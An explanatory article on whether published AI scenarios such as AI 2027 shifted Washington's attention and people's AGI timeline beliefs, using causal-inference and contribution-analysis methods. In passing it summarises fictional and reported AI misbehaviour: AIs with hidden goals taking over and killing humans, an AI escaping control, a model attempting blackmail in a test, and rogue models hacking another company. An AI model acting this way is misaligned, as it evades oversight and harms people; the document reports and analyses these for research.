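# Attributing shifts in policy attention and timeline beliefs to published AI scenarios

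## Published AI scenarios and the shifts credited to them

A published AI scenario is a dated public text that narrates, step by step, how advanced AI might develop and what might follow. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, posted an early example in August 2021, more than a year before the company released ChatGPT. Since 2024, several scenarios have reached readers well outside the AI industry. Journalists, critics and the scenario writers have credited them with drawing politicians' attention to the prospect of very powerful AI and with leading people to expect it sooner. These causal claims are hard to test because ChatGPT, newer models, security incidents and warnings from company insiders reached the same audiences over the same years.

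### The texts

Five texts are the main candidates. The earliest is *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the OpenAI team that studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. Aschenbrenner (2024) wrote that "AGI by 2027 is strikingly plausible", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly AI that matches humans across most cognitive work. The series came out on 4 June 2024. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) puts its length at 50,000 words on 165 pages.

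He based the date on an extrapolation. The computing power behind leading models was roughly tripling each year, and better algorithms contributed about as much again, for a combined tenfold gain a year. To this he added the gains from turning a chatbot into an agent that can carry out tasks. Four years of such progress had led from GPT-2, which he likened to a preschooler, to GPT-4, which he likened to a smart high-school student, and he expected another jump of that size by 2027. The series then describes AGIs automating AI research and making a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less, with the US government running its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Because the series is mostly argument, with only some narrative, it is a borderline case under the definition.

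*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the text that gets the most credit, appeared ten months later, on 3 April 2025. It narrates the coming years in short dated instalments, on a website with running statistics beside the text and supporting research supplements. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit. Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content with him, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it engaging. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

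Lifland went through the plot on episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI safety research. AI agents get better at programming through 2025 and 2026. By early 2027 they are close to taking over all coding at the leading company, the fictional OpenBrain, and China steals its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI. The AIs then speed up the research that produces their successors, and within about a year they reach superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Staff notice signs that the systems have goals of their own. Someone quits and leaks a memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. The story then has two endings. In the "race" ending, the AIs end up running everything and in 2030 kill almost all humans with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending, a few months'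 delay and a safer design turn out to be enough, though the people in charge could not have been confident of that. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote that they aimed for predictive accuracy and were not recommending anything.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The book illustrates this argument with a scenario in which one AI escapes and takes over. Yudkowsky and Soares decline to say when the catastrophe would come, so the book could make readers far more frightened without changing their views about when it would happen.

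Citrini Research, an investment-research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" in February 2026 as a memo looking back from 2028. In its scenario, AI works as intended, companies lay off white-collar staff, those people stop spending, and a financial crisis follows. Share prices fell soon after the memo appeared, which made it a separate test case for attributing shifts to a published scenario.

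The most recent of the five is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, by Larsen, Dean, Brendan Halstead, Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, AI companies make their research public, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. When they launched the text on 9 July 2026, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) explained that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal. They present the plan as a recommendation and only its consequences as predictions. The 2040 in the title is therefore the year the group would choose, not its forecast. This could mislead anyone studying beliefs about dates, because people who saw only the headlines might think the group's forecast had slipped by thirteen years.

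### Timeline beliefs, medians and modes

A timeline belief is a person's probability distribution over the date at which a defined level of AI arrives. People seldom state the whole distribution. They give one number, usually the median, which is the date with half the probability on each side, or the mode, which is the single most likely date. An invented forecaster shows how far apart the two can lie:

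| AGI arrives | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| before 2027 | 5% | 5% |
| in 2027 | 18% | 23% |
| in 2028 | 14% | 37% |
| in 2029 | 10% | 47% |
| in 2030 | 8% | 55% |
| after 2030, or never | 45% | 100% |

If no single later year gets more than a few percent, the mode is 2027. The median is 2030, the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50%. Beliefs about AI often have this lopsided shape, since the event cannot happen in the past but could happen many decades from now. The forecaster can consistently call 2027 the most likely year and give a 77% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of that year. If reading a scenario then leads the forecaster to move five percentage points from the years after 2030 into 2029, the median falls to 2029 but the mode stays at 2027.

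When Kokotajlo and his co-authors began drafting *AI 2027* in early 2024, his median for AGI was 2027. By publication it was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a January 2026 post by the AI Futures Project. But they left the story in 2027. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explained that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal year and that moving everything would have been annoying. He suggested treating the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case, meaning that about four futures in five would unfold more slowly.

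Press coverage missed much of this. When the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model at the end of 2025, the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* compared the old modal year with the new model's output at median settings. The group objected that these were different quantities. For the invented forecaster above, comparing an old mode with a new median would show a three-year delay even though the forecast had not changed. The group did revise its actual forecasts, to later dates during 2025 and back toward 2027 in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), but measuring those revisions requires comparing medians with medians.

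In comparing timelines, the milestone being forecast matters as much as the statistic reported. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, a critique of Aschenbrenner, Kannegieter (2024) took AGI to mean technology that can automate complex knowledge work at or above human level. Kokotajlo called AGI a "deliberately vague term" in an August 2026 interview with the law and national security publication Lawfare, and noted that some people think it already exists. For forecasting, his group uses a stricter standard, AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. In April 2025, Lifland's median forecast was 2031 for that standard and 2030 for AI that outperforms human programmers.

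Kokotajlo's *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* put the chance that companies will have automated AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%, which makes that date his median. In April 2025, his median for AGI was also 2028. The two forecasts are for different events, but they could easily be misread as showing that his timeline had hardly moved in seventeen months.

### The claim about politicians

Policy attention is the time, words and formal activity that lawmakers and officials give an issue, as distinct from what they decide. The most commonly cited evidence is that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*. Axios' *First look*, a news item on the 2040 proposal, mentioned this and said the scenario "created waves among AI researchers and the media". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, made a larger claim in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially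 been postponed*: "Many of the essay's talking points have resonated in Washington's talking points." He thinks the White House picks up its ideas from technology podcasts, and that the podcasts embraced the scenario without giving him a chance to rebut it.

Marcus regards *AI 2027* as fiction and has no wish to flatter it, which makes his account of its influence more interesting than its supporters' accounts. He is not neutral, though, because a warning about a bad text is more urgent if the text is powerful. His claim that the country has built its whole AI policy around the idea of imminent AGI also goes well beyond attention, to an effect on decisions. But that idea had other sources. The foreword to *AI 2027* notes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, and Aschenbrenner had named 2027 the summer before. Matching talking points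 cannot show which of these sources an official was drawing on.

A critic writing as SE Gyges accepts that Vance read the scenario but doubts that he took the intended lesson from it. In *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, the critic complains that readers have broadly taken it as "a cautionary tale about competition with China" and overlooked the danger of unsafe AI. If this is right, some of the attention credited to the scenario may predate it. Washington was worried about Chinese technology long before April 2025, so the scenario may not have put anything new on the agenda of officials who read it as confirming that worry.

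Counting the scenario's readers from its publication on 3 April 2025 would miss people who encountered its ideas earlier or through a game. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes a four-hour tabletop exercise, starting from the scenario's April 2027, and lists congressional staffers among past participants. A staffer who played the game may never have read the text, and one who played an early version encountered the ideas before publication.

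### The claim about dates

One stated aim was to change what people expect. Alexander hoped the scenario would "make our 3-5 year timeline feel plausible", or at least get people to say specifically why they disagreed. Lifland told AXRP that lots of people had read it and that "it feels more pressing or real if it's a scenario" than if it is an abstract argument. Marcus, again hostile, blames the belief in near-term AGI for distorting the economy as well as policy. He reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was angry to learn that the forecast had slipped. Krishnan's anger would suggest that at least one official had taken the date seriously, but the story comes from Marcus and doesn't show what Krishnan had expected before the scenario.

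Lifland's remark is about urgency. A person can find AI more pressing without changing their timeline, and can change their mind about AI in ways that have nothing to do with dates. For example, in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander listed what he had come to believe while working on the scenario, including that AI would frighten people through hacking before it did so through bioterrorism. Survey questions about worry will detect some of these changes, but detecting a change in timelines requires asking the same people about dates twice.

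Studying the scenario closely did not always persuade people, either. Forecasters at FutureSearch, a company that supplied independent estimates for the project, met with Kokotajlo and Lifland, two of the scenario's writers, studied their models and built adaptations. They concluded that AI able to outdo human programmers would take longer to arrive than in the scenario, because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. The scenario felt far-fetched to them. A year later, one of them wrote that many of its specific predictions looked scarily close to reality. If that account is right, the change came from the year's events rather than from the text or the meeting. Casual readers might be easier to persuade than professional forecasters with their own models.

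### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on the two claims. Legislative records and officials' own accounts show who mentioned a scenario, and when. Search, traffic and viewing figures give a rough measure of exposure to a scenario, whether by reading it, watching a video about it or hearing it summarised. Published forecasts and repeated opinion surveys track beliefs over time. In experiments, researchers randomly choose who sees an argument about AI risk and compare the groups' answers. Event studies compare what happened just after publication, to a share price for instance, with what would have been expected without it.

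## What it means for a text to cause a shift

The claim that a scenario influenced Washington could mean that officials came across it, spent more time on AI, changed their minds, changed what they say in public, or changed policy. Writers often present evidence for one of these as if it were evidence for another.

### Exposure, attention, belief, position and policy

Exposure to a scenario doesn't always lead people to pay more attention to AI. Suppose a congressional aide watches a video about *AI 2027* over lunch, then goes back to work on the farm bill. The view count goes up by one, but the office spends no more time on AI. Vance's reading of the scenario is also evidence of exposure, but it doesn't show how much time he spent on AI afterwards.

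Lawmakers can also pay attention to a warning without believing it. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reports that in September 2026, Republicans in Congress dismissed a round of apocalyptic warnings about AI as a money grab. A count of how often lawmakers talk about AI risk would rightly include these remarks, even though the speakers did not believe the warnings.

A change of belief may never show up in public. A senator might come to expect AGI before 2030 but keep quiet because her state is courting data centers and her party's leaders oppose regulation. Her speeches would not reveal the change, but an anonymous survey might.

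Public positions can shift without changing policy. After insiders at Anthropic warned that AI could end humanity, one House Democrat said, "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency" (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Eleven days later, *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead* (Oliphant, 2026) reported that Washington was alarmed but the president was not slowing down.

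The five don't have to happen in this order, either. A change in how a member of Congress votes is weak evidence that they changed their mind about AI, because they may have adopted the party's new line without believing it, or voted for a large bill with an AI clause without having thought about AI at all.

### The difference between two worlds

To define an effect, start with one outcome and one date, such as the number of congressional hearings on advanced AI held by the end of 2025. Let Y(1) be that number given that *AI 2027* came out on 3 April 2025. Let Y(0) be the number if it had not come out and everything else up to that day had been the same. The causal effect of publication is then

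Y(1) − Y(0).

The same formula works for beliefs. If a staffer's median date for AGI is 2029 with the scenario and would have been 2031 without it, the scenario's effect on that staffer's median is minus two years.

Statisticians call Y(1) and Y(0) potential outcomes. The idea goes back to Jerzy Neyman's 1923 work on agricultural field trials, and Donald Rubin popularised it in the 1970s, as *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) recounts. Before 1974, researchers who worked without randomised experiments seem to have had notation only for the outcome they observed, according to *For objective causal inference, design trumps analysis* (2008). In ordinary talk about influence, people still describe what happened after a scenario came out without saying what would have happened if it hadn't.

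The definition has to include a date because a text can make an event happen earlier without adding to the total number of events. If the scenario moved a hearing from September to May, its effect is one extra hearing as of 1 June and none as of 31 December.

"Without publication" is also ambiguous, because the AI Futures Project might have published nothing or might have published the same forecasts as a dry technical report. Lifland's remark that a scenario feels more real than an abstract argument is about the comparison with a technical report, which isolates the effect of telling the forecast as a story. A comparison with no publication would combine that effect with the effect of the forecast itself.

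The scenario's effect on congressional hearings is the number held after its publication minus the number that would have been held over the same period without it. Only the first number can be observed. The statistician Paul Holland named this the "fundamental problem of causal inference" in 1986. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* describes the limit as logical and not merely statistical. If Congress held nine hearings, counting them more carefully would not reveal how many it would have held anyway.

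Researchers therefore need a substitute for the unobserved world without the text, often people who did not see it. Having many people to compare helps less than one might expect, because the number of possible comparisons also grows. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) notes that a treatment can be distributed among N people in 2^N patterns, and that any two patterns make a valid causal comparison. For the 535 voting members of Congress, the number of possible patterns of who reads a scenario has 162 digits.

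The usual simplification is to assume that each person's outcome depends only on that person's own exposure. *Credible causal inference beyond toy models* (2024) notes that this assumption fails when one person's outcome depends on what others were exposed to. It is bound to fail for a much-discussed text, because lawmakers talk to one another and hear the same podcasts. Suppose ten lawmakers read a scenario and move their median date for AGI three years earlier, and ten colleagues who never read it hear about it from them and move theirs two years earlier. Comparing readers with non-readers gives an effect of one year, but publication moved the average member of the group by two and a half years. The claim about politicians concerns the effect of publishing a text, which could be much larger than the effect measured by randomly assigning people to read it.

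### Three cases for the "but for" test

Courts often ask whether a harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. Applying this "but for" test to a scenario means asking whether the shift would have happened without it. This is the subtraction above for a single event. Three invented cases show how well the test works and whether a scenario can be given a percentage share of the credit.

In the simplest case, a committee chair has already scheduled a hearing on AI and booked the witnesses when a scenario comes out. She reads it and borrows several of its phrases for her opening statement. The scenario changed her wording but had no effect on whether the hearing took place, because it would have happened anyway. Someone reading the transcript might easily conclude from the shared language that the scenario prompted the hearing. It would also be a mistake to give the scenario 20% of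 the credit for the hearing because a fifth of the statement echoes it, since that figure measures only shared wording. If the borrowed language later shapes a bill, that is an effect on the bill, not on whether the hearing took place.

Suppose a lawmaker with no plans for a hearing reads two scenarios in the same week, and either one alone would have persuaded him to hold a hearing. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Under the "but for" test, each text gets 0% of the credit, because the other would still have produced the hearing. The two shares add up to 0% even though the texts clearly caused the hearing, which would not have happened if neither had existed.

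One repair is to assign degrees of responsibility. *Responsibility and blame* defines an act's degree of responsibility as 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of other things that would have to change before the act became decisive. Here only the other text would have to be removed, so each text gets one half. This restores a total of 100%, but it ignores how much each text contributed. The paper concedes that two people who dump very different weights get equal halves, though intuitively the one who dumped 900 pounds is more responsible. It also cites a legal principle that a wrongdoer's responsibility isn't reduced when someone else was also a cause, which would give each text 100%.

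Timing complicates this further. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) uses the example of Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. If the rocks hit at the same time, each thrower is responsible to degree one half. If the bottle is already in pieces before Suzy throws, her degree of responsibility is zero. Similarly, if *Situational Awareness* convinced a lawmaker in the summer of 2024, then *AI 2027*, published the following spring, did not cause that belief, even if it would have been enough to convince him. The "but for" test assigns both texts zero responsibility whichever came first. To improve on that result, a researcher would have to know when the lawmaker changed his mind.

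In the last case, a scenario has no effect until an incident makes it credible. Kokotajlo used the two together in his Senate testimony. He cited a real attack by a "Swarm" of about a thousand on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and then asked the senators to picture swarms hundreds of times larger.

| Hearings held | With neither | With the first only | With the second only | With both |
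|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two texts, either one enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A scenario, then an incident | 2 | 2 | 5 | 9 |

Together, the scenario and the incident raise the number of hearings from two to nine, an increase of seven. Without the scenario there would be five hearings, four fewer. Without the incident there would be two, seven fewer. By the "but for" test, the scenario was responsible for 57% of the increase and the incident for 100%, so the shares add up to 157%.

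Evaluators of aid programmes know this problem well. *Contribution Analysis and Estimating the Size of Effects* (Ton, Mayne and colleagues, 2019) discusses CDC, a British government institution that tries to draw private investment into developing countries, often alongside other funders. When an investment needs both CDC and a partner, each can claim the full sum because the investment would not have happened without it, but a donor who adds up these claims counts the same money twice. One can also argue that neither can claim any of the sum, because neither would have achieved anything alone.

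*Causal Attribution Bounds* (2025), by the economist Jason Weitze, divides the combined effect of two causes into what each produces alone and what they produce jointly. Each cause gets full credit for what it produces alone, and any split of the joint part is defensible. In the invented case, the incident alone adds three of the seven hearings, the scenario alone adds none, and the other four need both. The scenario's share can therefore be anything from zero to four hearings (0% to 57%), and the incident's anything from three to seven (43% to 100%). The Shapley value, the best-known compromise, averages over the orders in which one could remove the causes, which gives the scenario two hearings and the incident five. Weitze points out that this is only one of many reasonable averages.

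This ambiguity would remain even with complete data. The table gives the number of hearings in all four worlds, which no real researcher could know, and the scenario's share is still a range. The same method gives each of the two texts a range of 0% to 100%. Weitze recommends reporting the range, and does so for two real experiments. The range was wide for an experiment on political framing and narrow for one on early childhood programmes, where the design had removed most of the joint effects.

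Weitze rules out one popular method, "last-touch" attribution, which advertisers use to credit a sale to the last ad the customer saw. This method can give all the credit to an ad that had no effect. People who write about policy can make the same mistake when they credit a hearing to whatever made the news the week before.

Assigning each cause a percentage of a shift makes sense when the causes' effects add up independently. If a scenario adds two hearings and an incident adds three, each regardless of the other, their shares are 40% and 60%. Scenarios and news about AI probably don't work this way, since a story about dangerous AI is presumably more persuasive to someone who has just read about a real incident. For many purposes, the shares don't matter. A donor deciding whether to fund another scenario needs to know what one more would add, given everything that has already happened,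 and can estimate that without dividing up credit for the past.

### Press coverage and other things in between

It is harder to estimate what would have happened without the scenario when several things change at once. An impressive new AI model can lead people to look for scenarios about AI, give reporters something to write about and worry lawmakers into holding hearings. Exposure to the scenario can also lead to hearings, either directly, when lawmakers act on what they have read, or through press coverage, when they act on what they saw in the news.

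In this diagram, new models are a confounder. They raise both exposure and hearings, so the two would rise together even if the scenario had no effect. An analyst should adjust for them, for instance by comparing months with similar news about new models.

Press coverage rises and falls with both exposure and hearings, but adjusting for it can hide a scenario's effect. Some of the coverage exists because of the scenario, which makes it a mediator, a step through which the scenario has its effect. Suppose a scenario leads to 40 extra articles, every 20 articles lead to one hearing, and the scenario affects hearings in no other way. Its effect is then two hearings. An analyst who compares only months with equal press coverage will find no difference in hearings between months with the scenario and months without it, and will wrongly conclude that the scenario had no effect.

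The error of matching months on press coverage can even make a scenario look as if it reduced attention. For example, two months may each have 40 articles, but only one has the scenario. That month may have been quiet otherwise, while the other month's coverage must have come from something else, perhaps a new model that also alarmed lawmakers directly. The month with the scenario may well show fewer hearings because less else was happening.

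Post-treatment bias occurs when an analyst adjusts for something that resulted from the treatment. It can arise when an analysis ignores the order of events. *A primer in causal inference* describes a reanalysis of a study on eating less meat. The study had followed people over time, but the original analysis treated the data as a single snapshot. Some interventions had appeared to increase meat eating, and the reanalysis suggested that flawed modelling may have been the reason. For a scenario, the remedy is to date the coverage. Articles that ran before anyone outside the project had seen the text can't be a result of it, so an analyst can safely use them to measure existing interest in AI. Later articles include some that the scenario prompted and some that would have run anyway.

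Holding press coverage fixed is appropriate for measuring how much a scenario affects its readers when the news stays the same. But the claim that a scenario shifted attention in Washington is about its total effect, so testing it requires letting coverage change in response to the scenario. Experiments involve the same choice. Weitze notes that when researchers randomly assign two causes, they override the process by which the first would have led to the second. If they decide who reads a scenario and who reads the news stories about it, their results can't show how many stories the scenario would have generated.

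### Attribution and contribution

To attribute a share of a shift to a scenario, a researcher needs an estimate of what would have happened without the scenario (the counterfactual) and a rule for dividing up joint effects. People who evaluate aid, health or education programmes often have neither. John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator, developed an alternative called contribution analysis. *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis* (Nielsen and Lemire, 2026) reports that it started in 1999 as a way to get more out of routine monitoring data, and that by 2011 Mayne was presenting it as a way to evaluate complex programmes without a counterfactual. *Contribution analysis* (Mayne, 2008) explains that the method is meant for situations in which an experiment is not practical.

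The method has six steps. The evaluator sets out the causal question, writes down a theory of change, gathers the existing evidence for it, drafts a provisional account of the contribution and the challenges to it, looks for more evidence where the account is weak, and revises the account. A theory of change is a chain of events with the assumptions behind each link. For a scenario, the chain might be that a podcast discusses it, an aide hears the podcast and writes a memo, and a committee chair reads the memo and calls a hearing. This chain assumes that the aide was not already writing such a memo, that the chair acted because of the memo, and that no one else had asked for the hearing. The evaluator checks each link and the rival explanations.

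The conclusion is that the scenario was, or was not, a contributory cause. Mayne's *Making causal claims* (2012) defines this as a necessary part of a package of factors that together were enough to produce the result, even if other packages could also have produced it. The definition, which draws on the philosopher J. L. Mackie, deals sensibly with all three invented cases. The chair who had already booked her hearing had a complete package before the scenario came out, so the scenario contributed nothing to the hearing taking place. Each of the two sufficient texts was enough when combined with a receptive lawmaker and a free slot in the calendar, so both contributed, although each had zero effect under the "but for" test. The scenario that needed an incident contributed, as did the incident.

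Showing that a text contributed to a shift does not establish how much of the shift it caused. A text that led to one hearing out of a hundred and a text that led to ninety would both count as contributory causes. Mayne (2019), in *Assessing the Relative Importance of Causal Factors*, thought that questions about relative importance likely had no quantitative answers, and that anyone asking them must first say what "importance" means. It could mean perceived influence, the role a factor played, the money spent on it, or the size of the obstacle it removed. Ton and colleagues agree that no one can put a number on a contribution when the factors work only in combination, but they think a plausible range is possible in other cases. For example, an evaluation of a private enterprise programme in Ethiopia combined case studies, a survey of firms and an economic model to produce lower and upper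 estimates of the jobs the programme had created.

A common objection is that contribution claims are too easy to make. Commenting on Mayne's brief, the evaluator Rick Davies worried that describing factors as "likely" necessary or sufficient makes a contribution easier to claim, "perhaps way too much". He quoted Michael Patton's concern that the criterion is "so weak that a finding of no contribution is extremely unlikely". This objection applies fully to published scenarios. *AI 2027* had so many readers, and Washington has held so many conversations about AI since, that a determined researcher could link it to almost any speech on the subject, and could probably do the same for Aschenbrenner's essays or a popular film about robots. Lemire (2010), in *Contribution Analysis*, made the related criticism that the method was good at identifying outside factors but did not adequately account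 for the extent of their influence.

In *Revisiting Contribution Analysis* (2019), Mayne replied that a robust theory of change guards against bias and that the opinions of the people involved are not central to a contribution claim. By his standards, then, a lawmaker's statement that a scenario had opened her eyes would not be enough to establish that it contributed to a change in her views. Mayne drew up 12 criteria for a robust theory of change. Nielsen and Lemire, who reviewed 53 publications on contribution analysis, count eight that concern the theory's assumptions. They also report the complaint that some evaluations are contribution analysis only in name, and they propose quality standards, including that evaluators test the main rival explanations openly and systematically. The World Bank's *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice* acknowledges uncertainty about which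 claims the method can support.

The reply is a good answer to careless work, but a harder problem remains. Calling a scenario a necessary part of a package means that the rest of the package would not have been enough without it, which is a claim about what would have happened without the scenario. *Causal Claims in Contribution Analysis* (Palenberg, 2023) traces how Mayne's views changed on whether the method could and should address such counterfactual questions. The method can hardly avoid them when it is applied to scenarios, because the serious rival explanation is always that lawmakers would have turned to AI anyway.

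Contribution analysis is still worth doing where the evidence could go against the claim. Ton and colleagues describe tests from a method called process tracing, some of which can rule out an explanation. The simplest is to check the dates. If a committee announced its hearing before anyone there had seen or heard of the scenario, the scenario did not prompt the hearing, even if many of the scenario's phrases appear in the transcript. A researcher can also run the whole procedure on a text that nobody thinks was influential. If that text passes too, the procedure is too lenient to support a claim about *AI 2027*.

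## Product launches, capability news and incidents as rival causes

From the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to the autumn of 2026, new models, public warnings and security incidents came so often that almost any rise in concern had several possible explanations. This supports the view that lawmakers would have turned to AI even without published scenarios. These rival causes can lead an analyst to misjudge a scenario's effect through a common cause, a coincidence in time, reverse causation or an interaction.

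### Four ways to misread the calendar

AI progress prompts people to write scenarios and gives everyone else a reason to worry. In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported that the length of software tasks AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate had been doubling about every seven months. Kokotajlo's team extrapolated this trend in one of the forecasts behind *AI 2027*. A congressional aide who followed METR's work might have shortened her timeline just as much without reading the scenario. If people like her were also more likely to read it, AI progress would be a confounder, and readers would have earlier timelines than non-readers even if the text had changed nobody's mind.

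An incident can closely follow a scenario's release without any link between them. The AI Futures Project launched *AI 2040* on 9 July 2026. Two weeks later, ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) described an AI system acting on its own to hack another company, a development "once seen only in science fiction". Someone who compared Congress in June with Congress in August would find much more alarm after the scenario. Only the two weeks before the incident became news could show the scenario's effect alone, and that is very little time for Congress to react to a long document.

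In reverse causation, interest in AI leads to scenarios. When audiences already care about AI, donors are more willing to fund scenarios, publishers to buy books about them and podcasters to invite their writers. Kokotajlo's 2021 story came out before ChatGPT, but the five main candidates all appeared between June 2024 and July 2026. Years with many scenarios would therefore be years of high interest even if no scenario had any influence. The order of events doesn't fully settle the direction of cause, because a writer who expects a hearing in June may hurry to publish in April. It helps to check whether interest was already rising before the text came out.

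A scenario can also interact with an incident. For example, a scenario might have no effect until an incident makes it credible, and the shift that follows can be a real effect of the scenario. An analyst who measures a scenario's effect in a quiet month therefore can't assume that the result holds in the month after a major hack.

### November 2022 to May 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky replied in *Time* on 29 March that six months was far too short and that large training runs should stop indefinitely worldwide.

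On 1 May, the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, had left Google to talk freely about the dangers. That year Hinton called it "quite conceivable that humanity is just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a lobbying study by the advocacy group Public Citizen, quotes this remark alongside the statement that the Center for AI Safety released on 30 May. The one-sentence statement, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war.

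None of these is a published scenario. Yudkowsky's article comes closest, but it is an argument rather than a dated narrative. Policymakers in Washington still responded. The White House called in the heads of the leading AI companies on 4 May, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May. Google searches about AI also rose that spring. So lawmakers did not need a scenario to start paying attention to advanced AI or to hear the claim that it might kill everyone.

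Timeline beliefs have also shifted without a published scenario. Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He had been impressed by what the new systems could do. If a survey had recorded his forecast in early 2022 and again in mid-2025, a careless analyst could have attributed a revision of several decades to *AI 2027*.

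Ranking the 2023 events by importance is much harder, because they led to one another. The pause letter named GPT-4, and Yudkowsky's article in *Time* was a response to the letter. If GPT-4 had come out a year later, there might have been no letter that March and no article. An estimate of the letter's effect that treats it as a separate shock will therefore include some of GPT-4's effect.

### The rise in lobbying

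Federal lobbying data cover a longer period. Tanglis and O'Grady searched disclosures filed with the House of Representatives and counted, for each year, the people who reported lobbying at least once on AI, data centers or autonomous vehicles.

| Year | Lobbyists on AI issues | Change on the year before | Share of all federal lobbyists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,311 | | 11% |
| 2021 | 1,269 | −3% | 10% |
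| 2022 | 1,332 | +5% | 11% |
| 2023 | 2,210 | +66% | 17% |
| 2024 | 3,101 | +40% | 24% |
| 2025 | 3,570 | +15% | 26% |

The number was flat for three years and then rose by two thirds in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT. About 79% of the increase between 2022 and 2025 had happened by the end of 2024, before *AI 2027* was published. Aschenbrenner's essays came out in June 2024, after the fastest year of growth. Kokotajlo's 2021 story had no visible effect on the series. That is weak evidence against scenarios in general, since he wrote it as a blog post for a small community and hardly anyone in Washington would have seen it.

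With six annual figures in this series, the estimated effect of *AI 2027* depends almost entirely on how the analyst projects the number of lobbyists without it. The 2025 figure is 34% higher than the average for 2023 and 2024, which was about 2,660 lobbyists. A simple before-and-after comparison would credit the scenario with that rise, although the number was already growing. If the analyst instead extends the previous year's increase of 891 lobbyists, the forecast for 2025 is 3,992, and the actual number is 422 lower. That method implies that the scenario reduced lobbying on AI, which is hard to believe. Growth more likely slowed because so many lobbyists already had AI in their portfolios.

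The series also tracks lobbying, which is only an indirect measure of lawmakers' attention. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of lobbyist-client pairings on AI in 2025. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most lobbyists, 91, and health care, finance and media companies had many too. Most of these clients were presumably worried about rules, contracts and electricity, not superintelligence. The number of people lobbying on data centers alone rose from 68 in 2022 to more than 400 in 2025. Even so, lobbying on an issue takes up congressional staff's time, and companies tend to hire lobbyists when they expect Congress to act. The rise from 2023 is good evidence that AI was becoming a normal subject of federal politics two years before *AI 2027* came out.

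### March to June 2025

*AI 2027* appeared in the middle of a busy season for AI and a frantic one for trade policy.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 March | METR publishes its result on the length of tasks AI can complete |
| 25 March | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro; OpenAI adds a popular image generator to ChatGPT |
| 2 April | President Trump announces tariffs on imports from most of the world |
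| 3 April | The AI Futures Project publishes *AI 2027* |
| 5 April | Meta releases its Llama 4 models |
| 9 April | Trump pauses many of the tariffs but raises those on China |
| 15 April | Nvidia discloses new US limits on selling its H20 AI chips to China |
| 16 April | OpenAI releases o3 and o4-mini, models that reason at length before answering |
| 22 May | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4; the House passes a budget bill that would block state AI laws for ten years |
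| 28 May | Axios reports a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs |
| 10 June | OpenAI releases o3-pro |

The model releases make it harder to credit *AI 2027* with changing timelines. Someone who brought a forecast forward in late April 2025 may have read the scenario, tried o3 or done both, and most people likely to do one were likely to do the other. Claude Opus 4 was released with a report that it had attempted blackmail in a test, which led to news coverage of AI with dangerous goals of its own. The proposed ban on state AI laws forced members of Congress to take positions on AI in May and June, whether or not they had read *AI 2027*.

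US share prices fell by almost 5% on the day *AI 2027* came out, and tariffs dominated the news for weeks. This probably reduced coverage of the scenario, so a count of press mentions in its first fortnight would understate how much attention it would have drawn in a calmer month. But the plot centers on a race with China, which the tariffs and chip restrictions made topical. A rival event can therefore hide a scenario's influence or produce effects that look like it, and the trade news in April 2025 may have done some of both.

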